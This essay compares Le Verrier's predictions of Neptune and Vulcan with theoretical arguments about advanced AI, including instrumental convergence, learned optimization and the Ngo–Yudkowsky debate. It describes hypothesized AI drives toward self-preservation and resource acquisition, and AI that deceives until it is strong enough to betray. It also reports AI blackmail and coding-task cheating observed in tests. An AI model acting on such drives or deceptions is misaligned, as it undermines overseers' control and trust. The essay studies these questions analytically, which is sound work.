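# What separated successful from failed theoretical predictions, and whether theory about advanced AI resembles them

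## Famous theoretical predictions and the question they raise about AI

A theoretical prediction is a claim about something nobody has yet observed, derived from a theory rather than from a past trend. Astronomers, physicists and biologists have made many such predictions, with mixed results. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also make them, about how machines far more capable than today's would behave. Researchers disagree about whether their reasoning deserves the trust that successful scientific predictions have earned. Two predictions by one French astronomer show why the question is hard.

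By the 1840s Uranus had strayed from the path that astronomers computed for it from Newton's law of gravitation. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and used the errors to calculate where that planet should be. His letter reached Johann Gottfried Galle at the Berlin Observatory on 23 September 1846, and that night Galle and an assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, found Neptune as a point of light missing from their star chart. Le Verrier had predicted a longitude of 325°58′, and *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) gives the planet's actual longitude as 326°57′, less than one degree away. Le Verrier later applied the same method to Mercury. In 1859 he reported that its perihelion, the point of its orbit nearest the Sun, was advancing by 38 arcseconds a century (about a hundredth of a degree) more than Newton's law allowed, and he proposed that unseen matter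 between Mercury and the Sun was the cause. When a country doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun's face, Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, computed an orbit and named the planet Vulcan. *A special centennial* (Sheehan and Misch, 2016) follows the search for Vulcan through the eclipses of 1860, 1868, 1869 and 1878, which produced no sighting that held up. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion without an extra planet, using general relativity, his new theory of gravity.

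In both cases Le Verrier named an observable, meaning something people can measure and about which the theory implies something definite. For Neptune it was a position in the sky, and he added that a good telescope would show the planet as a small disc, unlike a star. For Vulcan the observables were a spot crossing the Sun or a bright point beside it during an eclipse. According to Sheehan and Misch, Le Verrier recognized from the start that a single planet heavy enough to disturb Mercury would outshine Mercury, so astronomers should already have noticed it at an eclipse. He therefore at first preferred a ring of small bodies, which would be much harder to see and so to rule out.

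Both predictions also relied on background theory, the already tested laws and facts that a prediction takes for granted. Here these were Newton's law, the masses and orbits of the known planets, and more than a century of recorded positions. Le Verrier checked some of this himself. Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, describes how Le Verrier recomputed the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on Uranus, reworked the old observations and selected 262 modern ones, filling some 1,300 manuscript pages, apparently all in his own hand. The discrepancy shrank, but it was still too large to be explained by observational error.

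Predicting Uranus's position from Newton's law also requires a list of the bodies that pull on it. That list is an auxiliary assumption, an extra premise needed to derive something observable from a theory, and it may be what is wrong if the prediction fails. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that a failed prediction shows only that at least one premise is wrong, without showing which. Krajnović lists several explanations astronomers had for Uranus's departure from its predicted path: inaccurate old observations, a collision with a comet, a resisting medium in space, a massive moon, and a law of gravity that changes at great distances. According to Laskar, Le Verrier was willing to doubt gravitation only as a last resort. That approach worked for Uranus, whose discrepancy came from an undiscovered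 planet, but it failed for Mercury, because there the law itself was wrong. He could not have known this in advance from the discrepancies themselves.

Auxiliary assumptions can also be wrong without doing much harm. Le Verrier began by placing his planet at 38 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. He took that figure from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the planets' spacing that has no basis in Newton's theory. *Legacy and Refinements*, an online reconstruction of the calculation, gives his published distance as 36.2 and the true one as 30.1. A heavier planet farther out pulls on Uranus much as a lighter one closer in does, so the data determined Neptune's direction far better than its distance. Galle needed only the direction to find it.

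The opposite of prediction here is accommodation, which means fitting a theory to facts that people already know. The hypothesis of an unseen planet accommodated the known irregularities in Uranus's orbit. It became a prediction when Le Verrier used it to calculate a longitude where nobody had yet found anything, and an advance prediction because he put that longitude on record before Galle looked. A rival British claim shows why the record matters. After the discovery, British astronomers announced that John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, had calculated the planet's position months before Le Verrier. But Adams published none of this work until November 1846, and the note that supposedly proves his priority bears a vague date in a different handwriting from the rest. Krajnović therefore credits Le Verrier with the prediction.

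Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from predicting a result than from accommodating one that is already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) traces the dispute to William Whewell, who thought that a theory could not predict a surprising result by chance, and John Stuart Mill, who thought that such successes impress only the ignorant. A thought experiment by the philosopher Patrick Maher helps explain the appeal of Whewell's view. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, recites the results and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses beforehand, including heads on toss 100, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about toss 100, because 99 correct predictions are strong evidence of a reliable method. The philosopher Karl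 Popper argued that a successful prediction should count only if it was risky, meaning that it would probably have failed if the theory were false.

Whether a theory predicts a fact or only accommodates it can depend on how the theory was built, as well as on which came first. Astronomers had known about Mercury's extra motion for more than fifty years when Einstein explained it. But some philosophers treat his explanation as nearly as good as a prediction because, they argue, he did not use Mercury's orbit to construct his theory.

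### The arguments about advanced AI

"Theory about advanced AI" here means a small group of arguments about agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. The arguments are written in ordinary language and yield no numbers or exact derivations. This makes them different from the scaling laws of machine learning, which are formulas that researchers fit to measurements of how a model's errors fall as its size, data or computing power grows.

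One argument is that capable agents come to behave like expected utility maximizers. According to expected utility theory, a consistent chooser acts as if it weights the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. An inconsistent chooser wastes resources. If it will pay a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, a trader can repeat the cycle and keep taking its money. Whatever makes agents more competent should therefore tend to remove such patterns. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, which assign a value to each outcome. He went further in a conference talk on the paper, saying that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on one particular architecture. Eliezer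 Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, is the best-known defender of this line of thought.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. A machine built to count grains of sand and a machine built to calculate the digits of pi would both get further with more computing power, and neither could continue if someone switched it off. Omohundro argued that advanced systems of any design would have "drives" to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* and worded it more cautiously, writing that "many intelligent agents" are likely to pursue such means.

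The remaining argument is that training an agent on a goal does not necessarily produce an agent that holds that goal. Training rewards behaviour, and agents with different aims can behave the same way throughout training, then differ when circumstances change. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, sets out this argument. Humans are the usual example, since natural selection favoured reproduction but people now use contraception.

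These arguments depend on one another. Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do without having one to study. If its designers can reliably give it a goal, one can predict that it will pursue that goal. If they copy it from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. Otherwise, one can use instrumental convergence and ask what the agent would have reason to do under almost any goal. Hubinger and his co-authors cast doubt on the first method, and the second does not apply to systems that aren't copied from a brain. Predictions about such systems therefore depend heavily on instrumental convergence.

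The terms from astronomy apply roughly to arguments about AI. Expected utility theory is the background theory. The auxiliary assumptions include that future systems will be agents with lasting goals, and that nobody will have found a way to counteract the drives that Omohundro described. In a written debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo said that getting from Yudkowsky's abstract account of goal-directed agents to a forecast of human extinction requires another assumption, that nothing else will come along to break that account or make it much less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such premises aloud. It is less clear what the observable is. Bostrom's "likely" and "many" are much less precise than a longitude with a margin of error, and none of the arguments includes a date.

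### Judging an argument by its record

Galle could test Le Verrier's claim in one clear night. Researchers test existing AI systems, but the arguments concern much more capable agents. Waiting for a decisive observation is also a poor plan, because if the arguments are right, that observation may be the predicted disaster. Anyone deciding now how much to believe the arguments has to look at indirect evidence, including how similar reasoning has turned out before. In the 2021 debate, Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with expected utility theory, and called their absence a large warning sign. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major data points for general intelligence, natural selection and human beings, and that one has to reason from those as well as one can.

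Car insurers face a milder version of this problem whenever a new customer applies. The insurer cannot observe next year's accidents, so it looks up past drivers who resemble the applicant, say 20-year-olds with small cars in a large city. That group is the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge a new one. The base rate is the share of cases in the class that had a given outcome, so if 90 out of 1,000 such drivers made a claim last year, the base rate is 9 per cent. But the applicant may also belong to the class of 20-year-olds who drive only at weekends, where the rate might be 4 per cent, so the estimate depends on which class the insurer picks.

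In 1859, astronomers had a reference class for Vulcan, namely planets that had strayed from their computed paths, and its one success was Neptune. According to PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, Le Verrier's colleagues did not doubt his result for Mercury and welcomed it, since they expected an unexplained motion to lead to a discovery. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) lists five puzzles that physicists could try to solve either by adding something unseen or by changing the theory. Something unseen did explain the puzzles of Uranus and of beta decay, a form of radioactivity. For beta decay, Wolfgang Pauli proposed a new particle, the neutrino, in the early 1930s, and experimenters detected it in 1956. Mercury required a new theory. The paper left open the two cases that concern dark matter and dark energy.

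On that list, two of the three settled predictions of unseen things were right, but three cases are too few to support much. Lahav and Massimi also chose their cases to illustrate a point, and famous examples are a poor sample of everything theorists have proposed. Judging arguments about advanced AI by a track record therefore requires a longer list that includes little-known failures, and a reason to think the arguments belong on it.

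People who discuss the comparison fall roughly into three camps. Some think the arguments about advanced AI follow from principles so deep and general that the arguments deserve considerable confidence before anyone can test them directly. Others think nobody has seriously tested these arguments, and that their defenders cannot claim the authority of sciences whose predictions passed tests. Still others would trust theory about advanced AI only as far as tests on similar cases, such as existing AI systems, support it.

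## The case that arguments about advanced AI rest on deep general principles

The most confident defenders of the arguments about advanced AI think they follow from a structure so simple that it should turn up in any system that is good at getting things done. They do not claim a record of successful predictions like Newton's. Eliezer Yudkowsky sees this structure, which expected utility theory describes, in almost all purposeful behaviour, whether or not the agent thinks in those terms. In their 2021 debate, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about why human purposefulness still works so far from the conditions in which it evolved. Ngo credited people's ability to reflect on their own aims, or close similarities between the old environment and the new one. Yudkowsky answered that although the brain is large, the coherence in it is simple, and that a very simple pattern can carry over to cases that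 are only weakly similar. On this view, the pattern would also carry over to an AI that solves many new kinds of problem.

Yudkowsky complained during the debate that most of his critics had never worked with a generalization that reaches well beyond the cases that suggested it, and so heard his claims as something like "capitalism explains everything wrong with the world." The AI safety researcher John Wentworth agreed. He argued that some theories make nontrivial predictions about many new kinds of case, and that people who have used enough of them, in fields such as physics or economics, learn to recognize them in advance. He knew of no quick way to teach this skill. That is a problem for outsiders, because a person who has it and a person who merely feels sure will say the same things, and Ngo wanted evidence that would distinguish them.

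### The exchange over advance predictions

Ngo asked whether the predictive successes of economics were important evidence that expected utility theory is powerful. Yudkowsky thought economics was far too narrow a field to consider, and said the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. He argued that natural selection shaped human ancestors to survive on the savanna, yet their descendants went to the Moon. Since no ancestor needed a rocket, selection must have produced a general ability to find ways to achieve outcomes. Ngo replied that he was asking more specifically for successful predictions people had made using the theory.

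Yudkowsky said that there are few such advance predictions, because people have usually made the same predictions earlier on shallower grounds. His example was evolutionary psychology, which explains features of the mind by how they helped ancestors reproduce, and so predicts that humans will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. An imaginary sceptic named Simplicio objects that everyone already knew about orgasms, so this is common sense rather than an advance prediction. Yudkowsky answers that the universe could have looked different. If evolution had not shaped minds, organisms might just as well have wanted to roll down hills. A familiar fact can be strong evidence for a theory if no rival theory gives a reason to expect it.

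The case of Mercury shows that this is sound as a point about evidence. But Einstein did not build his theory from Mercury's orbit, whereas the people who developed expected utility theory already knew that humans have wants and make plans. This makes it harder to judge how much human behaviour supports expected utility theory.

Ngo accepted that most predictions of expected utility theory would not be new. But biologists have derived novel predictions from evolution, he said, and he expected the same of expected utility theory if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky predicted that an AI trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the possible paths to them, and will roughly multiply the two to divide limited resources between competing plans. Ngo pointed out that this was not yet a successful prediction. Yudkowsky then listed things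 that anyone can observe: people want some things more than others, and a person who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making it. Ngo found it strange that the theory had such strong implications for things nobody could verify but gave so little insight into things people could. Yudkowsky said that its claims about both were of the same kind, and that his fears about AI did not depend on anything more exotic.

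Ngo said he kept asking because people tend to overestimate how much the data favour a theory that fits the known data beautifully. He called falsifiable predictions "approximately the only reliable way" to avoid this. He added that many people have overapplied evolutionary psychology, and that it is very difficult to tell which ones without advance predictions. Yudkowsky objected that a theory cannot be made to fit arbitrary data if its user derives the predictions validly. Ngo agreed, but said they were arguing about exactly whether Yudkowsky's own derivations were valid.

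Ngo considered it a major omission that nobody had used a theory of intelligent agency to make successful predictions about natural selection or human beings, since these were the only two examples available to reason from. Yudkowsky replied that he would love to have a theory with detailed and confirmed advance predictions, but compared this to wanting ten billion dollars.

He conceded that he was less confident about AI than he would be about thermodynamics. If this were thermodynamics, he said, there would be no debate, and he would simply tell the inventor of a perpetual motion machine that it could not work. He said only that things look a certain way with AI, and that people should stay alert for a "miracle", his word for an unexpected development that could avert disaster. He compared himself to someone lost in a forest, who should guess which way is north instead of lamenting the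 lack of a tested theory of forests, but should not walk as confidently as someone with a detailed map.

Yudkowsky remains very confident despite this concession. Earlier in the debate, Ngo had asked whether the chance that a miracle would save humanity was more or less than 10 per cent. Yudkowsky said less, largely because people seemed unprepared to take advantage of one. Nate Soares, who moderated the debate and works with Yudkowsky, suspected that the two men disagreed about which conclusions can be drawn from a given observation. He thought this might explain why Yudkowsky concentrated his probabilities on a few outcomes and Ngo did not.

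### Trusting an abstraction and trusting a law of nature

Yudkowsky also asked whether numbers, addition and probability count as deep fundamental theories. Ngo said they do, and that all three have led to successful novel predictions. For probability, he cited applications of the central limit theorem, which implies that the sum of many independent random quantities usually follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky answered that by that standard he could take credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility, but he thought this would be too easy and would show little about whether the same structure appears inside an advanced AI.

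Yudkowsky later explained that Newton's law of gravitation describes how the universe happens to work. Since the universe could have worked differently, the discovery of Neptune was evidence for the law. Addition and probability are valid whatever the universe is like, and our trust in addition doesn't come from a bold prediction it once made. For theories of this second kind, the question is how anyone knows that a particular thing in the world comes close to the abstraction. Yudkowsky compared Ngo's demand to asking Newton to prove that calculus is powerful, when the useful question was whether the planets move as Newton's equations require.

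Conservation laws are an intermediate case. Physicists developed thermodynamics slowly, partly by studying heat engines. But the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that energy is conserved if the laws of physics stay the same over time. Anyone who understands the proof can see that energy must be conserved in a world with such laws, and doesn't need to test each new perpetual motion machine. Yudkowsky's supporters think expected utility theory earns trust in a similar way.

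A valid abstraction may not apply to a new case. A litre of alcohol and a litre of water make less than two litres of mixture, so adding the volumes gives the wrong answer even though the arithmetic is valid. If a theory cannot be false, all the risk of error lies in the assumption that it fits the case at hand. Yudkowsky's early focus on self-improving AI ran into this risk. He defends the argument as correct but about the wrong subject matter, because deep learning produced powerful systems by another route.

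Ngo doubts that the abstraction is precise enough to apply. He argues that expected utility is well defined in simple artificial settings but may be only a suggestive metaphor elsewhere. Money flows and economies can be turbulent, but fluid dynamics is not a theory of the economy. He values advance predictions because they help to separate precise ideas from metaphors. Some defenders reply that a critic should point to the particular feature of AI that breaks the comparison. Ngo thinks this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side, since people would also have to accept grand theories linking AI to capitalism, or to symbolic logic, until somebody refuted them. His argument is the stronger one, because checking that a trained neural network contains weighted outcomes and plans is much harder than checking that apples in a basket behave like numbers.

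### Hard calls and easy calls

*Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, distinguishes hard calls, such as the year in which a technology will arrive, from easy calls, which people with the right knowledge can make even when they can't predict the details. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the date of superintelligence as a hard call, but they think it is an easy call that superintelligence would kill everyone if someone built it with anything like present methods.

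Yudkowsky had used the same idea in earlier essays. In *Belief in Intelligence* he imagines a friend driving him to the airport in an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict any of the turns, but he can predict where the car will end up, because he knows his friend wants to reach the airport and drives well enough to do it. *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.* describes a man who puts his chance of winning a lottery at fifty-fifty, since either he wins or he doesn't. It takes hardly any knowledge to tell him that he will almost certainly lose, though this might sound like a bold forecast. Yudkowsky calls such a statement an antiprediction. He believes some claims about AI sound startling in the same way, because human experience covers such a narrow range of possibilities.

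His parable *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* addresses the complaint that a forecast without a date is unfalsifiable. The spokesperson for a Ponzi scheme, which pays old investors with new investors' money, points to its perfect record of payments. An epistemologist, a philosopher who studies knowledge, expects the scheme to collapse but admits it might last another two years. The spokesperson then says that no observation could count against this theory. Readers can see that the epistemologist is right, so the lack of a date does not by itself discredit a forecast.

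In each of these examples, though, the forecaster knows something that may not be known about AI. The passenger knows where the driver wants to go. A lottery's odds follow from the number of tickets, and a Ponzi scheme must run out of money once new deposits no longer cover its payments. Yudkowsky himself argues that developers of advanced AI may not know what goal their training has produced, so he has to predict the outcome from instrumental convergence. His prediction is an easy call only to the extent that this thesis is secure.

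Reasoning about endpoints also yields few predictions that people can check along the way. In a follow-up conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky could not think of any predictions he had made between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before it matched human generality. He said that his model did not lead him to expect to know such things, except in a "rare flash of predictability".

### What the utility theorem rules out

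Expected utility theory does have a rigorous mathematical core. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that choose between lotteries, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. It involves four conditions on an agent's preferences, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley sets out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023):

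- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still does after someone mixes the same chance of Z into both.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers Y to some other such gamble.

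According to the theorem, an agent meets all four conditions if and only if each outcome can be given a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …, where each p is the probability of an outcome and each u is its utility. The numbers come from the agent's own preferences. For example, if a traveller likes taxis best and walking least, we can give the taxi a utility of 1 and walking a utility of 0. If the traveller is then indifferent between a certain bus ride and a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of a taxi and a 40 per cent chance of walking, the bus has a utility of 0.6.

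The theorem does not show that capable agents will meet the conditions. Yudkowsky relies on the argument about circular trades for that, and Ngo quotes his version of it in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Yudkowsky concludes that people should not expect to predict a particular violation in a highly optimized agent's behaviour.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this rules out no behaviour, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that only twitches perfectly maximizes expected utility if the complete history of the universe in which it makes exactly those twitches has a utility of 1 and every other history has a utility of 0. Yet this robot poses no threat to anyone.

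Ngo's essay examines an example Yudkowsky had used to illustrate incoherence. An agent pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up where it started with $150 less. But if the agent cares about whole histories, it may like round trips. Yudkowsky's argument therefore seems to require that agents care about the state of the world at single moments. Ngo answers that the theorem contains no such requirement, and that such a requirement would rule out sensible goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years. The traveller also never returns to exactly the same state, since it is older by the end of the trip. An observer has to decide which differences matter before calling the trip circular, and the theorem doesn't specify how to do that. Ngo later added a note saying that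 he no longer had confidence in the essay's two definitions of coherence but still stood by its general argument.

Thornley argues that none of the theorems AI safety writers usually cite shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else risk ending up with less than it could have had. The arguments about circular trading do bear on this claim, but they need extra assumptions. For example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. This person's preferences have a gap, which violates completeness. If they were simply indifferent, the dollar would settle the matter. A trader might get them to swap the egg and the dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone. They can prevent this by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Thornley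 shows that, under certain assumptions, this policy never forces such agents to act against their preferences, so they can avoid this kind of exploitation without maximizing expected utility. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends all four conditions, but Thornley notes that its arguments for the other three assume completeness.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, a critic complained that by Thornley's standard there would be no impossibility theorems about voting either. Thornley replied that his definition of a coherence theorem came from earlier authors. A follow-up essay, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, stated the disputed claim more precisely and proved that it is false in general.

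Shah and Thornley both conclude that the mathematics alone does not show that advanced AI will pursue goals in the worrying sense. Shah can find a utility function for any agent by fitting it to what the agent actually does. Thornley describes agents that have no utility function, which is compatible with Shah's claim because Thornley considers preferences, including those between options that the agent never receives.

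The best reply is that nobody needs to use the mathematics alone. Once someone specifies which resources an agent has and what it uses them for, the theorem does rule out some behaviour. Wentworth, for example, predicts that bacteria will not waste energy turning one nutrient into another and back again. If they did, a theorist could still invent a utility function that valued the cycle, but it would only restate the behaviour and would not help predict what the bacteria did next. Shah accepts that the theorem has content when people apply it to a particular system, and that Yudkowsky's argument works if one assumes that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's reasoning technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts'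 *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour but that agents plausibly become more goal-directed as they become more coherent.

The argument therefore still needs the premise that very capable systems will care about things. Shah thinks this is probably true but far from obvious. He can imagine superintelligent expert systems, programs that answer questions in a specialized field, that care about nothing. He also finds it questionable at best that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cares about anything. Whether later systems care about anything depends on how people build and train them.

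## The case that these arguments are untested and cannot borrow the authority of science

The prediction that training will give AI systems dangerous goals is a claim about how training works, and critics want evidence for it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, looked for such evidence in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and found mostly parables. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have a stake in the answer. They take the book's thesis to be that AIs trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. In the chapter that argues for this, the three critics found a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about a fictional company, but effectively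 no experimental research.

They ask that a prediction about superintelligence follow from a theory that has evidence behind it. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. If the theory makes testable predictions only about future superintelligent systems, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that in practice no observation could count against it. Newton's law met their condition because astronomers had long tested it on planets they could see before Le Verrier applied it to one nobody had seen.

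Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of always fitting their theory to new evidence after the fact. According to the essay, the two men foresaw neither today's language models nor how easily developers would get systems that capable to behave in a friendly way, then said their theory had been compatible with both all along. Barnett and colleagues don't decide whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or had made them too vague to be proved wrong, but they think the criticism holds either way.

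Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a model's friendly talk is weak evidence about its goals, because developers trained it to talk that way. Barnett and colleagues answer that anyone's friendliness could be dismissed like this. A coworker who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes this without specific evidence. People have long experience of coworkers, however, and none of AI systems powerful enough to gain from betrayal, which weakens the comparison. Hubinger and his co-authors had also set out the reasoning behind Yudkowsky and Soares's reply in 2019, so it was not invented to explain away friendly chatbots.

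However, Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. (They believe this behaviour looks alien, while Barnett and colleagues believe it looks human, but that is a separate dispute.) An observation can raise confidence in a theory only if failing to observe it would have lowered that confidence. So if the bad behaviour supports the theory, good behaviour must count against it at least a little.

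Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They write that the theory "would most naturally predict" AIs plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely, if ever, catch AIs doing this. But if the theory predicts this, it is falsifiable, and they are describing evidence against it. S.K., who answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong, denies that the theory predicts this, because no existing model could survive without people or take over, so none would gain by trying. The two sides disagree about what the theory implies for today's systems, which is a common problem with arguments in ordinary language and part of what Barnett and colleagues are complaining about.

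Their essay also attacks the book's comparison of AI training with evolution, and its claim that engineers will get only one try. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that safety methods must work the first time an AI is strong enough to kill everyone, although engineers can test them only on weaker systems. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between the two kinds of system. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but still cannot conquer the world. They argue that AIs will pass through similar intermediate stages, in which engineers can notice and correct problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That record is good evidence about faults that appear early, but weaker evidence about a system that behaves well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise.

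The essay ends by comparing the book's method to theology. It says that belief in a flat Earth is false but starts from observation, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about idealized, all-powerful beings that do not exist. But Pauli also reasoned his way to something nobody had observed, so the comparison adds little without the charge that nobody can test the theory.

### Is falsifiability symmetric?

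Some defenders answer that a theory is unfalsifiable only relative to another theory, when both make the same predictions about everything people can observe for now. If one theory predicts that superintelligence will kill everyone, another predicts that it will be safe, and both fit today's systems, the complaint applies equally to both. They give the example of a dog in a burning room. Someone who says the fire will spread and kill the dog can be tested against someone who expects the fire to go out, but not yet against someone who expects it to spread and somehow spare the dog. On this account, people who warned early about powerful AI agents risked being proved wrong by those who thought such systems would not arrive in their lifetimes.

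Their opponents keep to the usual definition, under which a theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. Under this definition, a claim can be unfalsifiable even when its opposite is falsifiable. The messiah's return would contradict "the messiah will not return", but no number of days without him would contradict "the messiah will return". Defenders respond that each of those days still makes the prophecy slightly less credible. This is true if the prophet gives some probability to an early return, but a forecaster who declines to discuss dates has not clearly done so.

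The defenders are right that nobody can check a prediction about what a superintelligence would do, whether frightening or reassuring, before such a system exists. But that does not justify great confidence on either side. Someone who is nearly certain of an outcome can usually say something definite about what will come before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth, for example, can say where it will appear in the sky before it hits. There are exceptions. A physicist can be almost sure that an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay within an hour, without being able to say when. But physicists know the half-life from measuring many such atoms, and nobody has measured anything comparable for superintelligent agents.

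Sceptics have also made failed predictions. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, lists several by Pinker, a psychologist who doubts that AI threatens humanity. In 2022, when language models could not reliably add one trophy to two, Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome such failures, but GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that current models could not work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was alive in the afternoon, and doubted that they would improve exponentially. By October 2026, Alexander points out, an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander picked these examples to embarrass an opponent, and they concern AI's capabilities rather than its goals, but they do count against the argument that AI is safe because it will stay weak.

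### Where a probability of extinction could come from

Many people state their confidence as a number. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) reports that Alexander puts the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at between one in five and one in three. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) say they know of only three ways to justify such a number to a sceptic. An inductive estimate extrapolates from past cases, a deductive estimate follows from a reliable model of how the world works, and a subjective estimate reports the forecaster's own judgement.

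A car insurer's estimate is inductive, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that the choice of reference class might change it by only about 20 per cent. Reference classes are harder to choose for political events. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever done so, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock argued that forecasters could still treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction by AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor object that none of these helps with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

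Their example of a deductive estimate comes from fiction. Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Real life rarely allows such estimates, but asteroid risk can be estimated in nearly this way. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small ones, which show how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend that relationship to larger asteroids. They can also use nuclear test data and some physics to calculate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk is the frequency of impacts above that threshold.

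The asteroid calculation works because an impact is a purely physical event. For AI, the corresponding unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming that it must perform about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this method far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it does not address loss of control. Instrumental convergence is an argument about loss of control, but it provides no probabilities.

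The remaining basis for these forecasts is judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and strong records in forecasting, estimated various risks and tried to persuade one another. The experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent, but a quarter of them said 12 per cent or more and another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. Few participants changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found the same kind of speculation that anyone might offer, with no quantitative model of how things would go wrong. In *The Doom Franchise*, the computer scientist Ben Recht (2026) complains that charts and simulations give forecasts of doom an "illusory objectivity".

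### Can a forecaster's record settle it?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's past record would not reveal a habit of overstating rare risks, so even the forecaster with the best record may overstate them. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a number below 1 per cent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, their forecasts differ on only about one event in a hundred, and by at most one percentage point.

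They then calculate how many forecasts F needs for a 95 per cent chance of outscoring G. G's minimum, ε, is 0.01 here. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, and under it F's average advantage is roughly ε². Luck makes individual scores vary much more than that, with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts is uncertain by about √(0.1/N). For this uncertainty to be smaller than ε², N must be around 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Under it, the advantage is about ε³, and N rises to around 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

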